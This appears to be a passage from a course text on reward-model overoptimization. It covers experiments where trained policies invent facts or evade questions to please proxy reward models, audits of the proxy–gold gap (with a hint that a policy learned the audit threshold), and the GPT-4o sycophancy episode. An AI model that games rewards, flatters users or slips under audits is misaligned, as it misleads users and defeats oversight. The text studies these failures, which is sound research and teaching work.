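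| Policy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented items described as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen trained on the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen trained on the Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama trained on the Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama trained on the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

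The Qwen proxy rewarded confident details, so policies trained on it made things up even more often than before. The Llama proxy rewarded answers that looked diligent, and its policies typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Neither proxy measured whether answers were true. The average gold reward probably did not fall because the ordinary test prompts rarely contained questions of this kind. Students whose gold reward curve stays flat should test a few dozen prompts written to expose a suspected flaw.

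The researchers then used the gold reward in training through random audits. Unaudited responses received their proxy reward, while audited ones received their gold reward, minus a fine if the proxy–gold gap exceeded a tolerance. The researchers varied the chance of an audit and the size of the fine while keeping their product at 1. With a 5 per cent chance and a fine of 20 per unit of excess, a response whose gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.5 is fined 10 points if audited, or 0.5 on average. With a 2 per cent chance and a fine of 50 per unit, the fine rises to 25 points but the average is still 0.5.

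Because the gold reward now shaped the training, it was no longer an independent measure of the policies. Two language models from an unrelated family instead compared each final policy with its starting point.

| Training condition | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% |
| Audit 2% of responses, fine of 50 | 67.2% |
| Audit 5%, fine of 20 | 70.9% |
| Audit 20%, fine of 5 | 71.4% |
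| Gold reward for every response | 75.7% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones, probably in part because a rare, very large fine dominates the training update in which it occurs. The researchers also tried targeted audits, which checked a response when its proxy scored it much higher than a proxy from another family did. These reached 73.1 per cent but audited 8.2 per cent of responses instead of the planned 5. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the audit threshold, as if the policy had learned where it was, but the excess was not statistically clear when compared with random audits.

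One result conflicts with the optimism about ensembles. Rewarding the lower score of two proxies from different families reduced the win rate to 61.4 per cent, below the rate with no audits, and made responses much longer. Coste and colleagues used five proxies from one family and judged with a gold model, so either difference could explain the disagreement. A class that tries an ensemble should read the winning responses as well as plot their gold reward.

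### The GPT-4o update, which had no gold score

Developers of a public chatbot have no gold score to audit with. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after the GPT-4o update described earlier, the model flattered users, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the added signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

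The episode shows why the second bracket matters. The clicks were real human judgements, and a reward model could have predicted them perfectly without preventing the problem. The A/B tests that supported the release also measured users' reactions to the new model, so they could easily miss the same problem. They resemble the second reward model in the Anthropic experiment, which learned from the other half of the same data. Human testers could have provided a more independent check, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI told them to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy.

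A single gold score would also have been hard to define. OpenAI notes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality can't suit them all.

The episode doesn't correspond to a point on a published curve, because OpenAI changed the mix of rewards. The update may have aimed at a worse target instead of optimizing too hard for the old one, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. The experiment by Wang and colleagues offers a clue, though. Their proxies didn't reward agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion, and sycophancy didn't grow during training. They expect that it would grow if the reward favored agreement, and clicks from users who like being agreed with may be such a reward.

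### What a student may claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "On these prompts, this proxy's gold reward falls at large n" | A held-out fall whose interval excludes zero |
| "Noisier labels or fewer comparisons bring the fall closer in this setup" | Curves from several proxy seeds at each setting |
| "Larger proxies peak later" | Proxies from one family, over at least a hundredfold range of sizes, with several seeds each |
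| "Gold reward follows αd − βd²" | A correct prediction well past the peak, and a rival formula that fails there |
| "Reinforcement learning would do the same" | Several trained policies, compared with best-of-n at equal proxy reward |
| "This proxy is safe to optimize" | Far more than a flat gold line: longer sweeps, trained policies and prompts that target likely flaws |
| "People would find these answers worse" | Blind comparisons by people |

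A single class can usually support the first two claims. It may also be able to run a small test of the last one, in which the students compare the winner at the gold peak with the winner at a larger n, in random order and without knowing which is which.

The number of prompts limits how small a difference such a test can detect. With one judgement on each of 100 prompts, the class has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if people prefer the later winner about 36 per cent of the time or less. Detecting a preference of 45 per cent with the same probability takes about 780 prompts, or 26 comparisons for each of 30 students. At 64 responses per prompt, the class would have to generate about 50,000 responses, half as many as in the main sweep, but wouldn't need to score them with the gold model. The proxy must be weak enough to peak well before n = 64, so the class should choose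 it from an earlier sweep.
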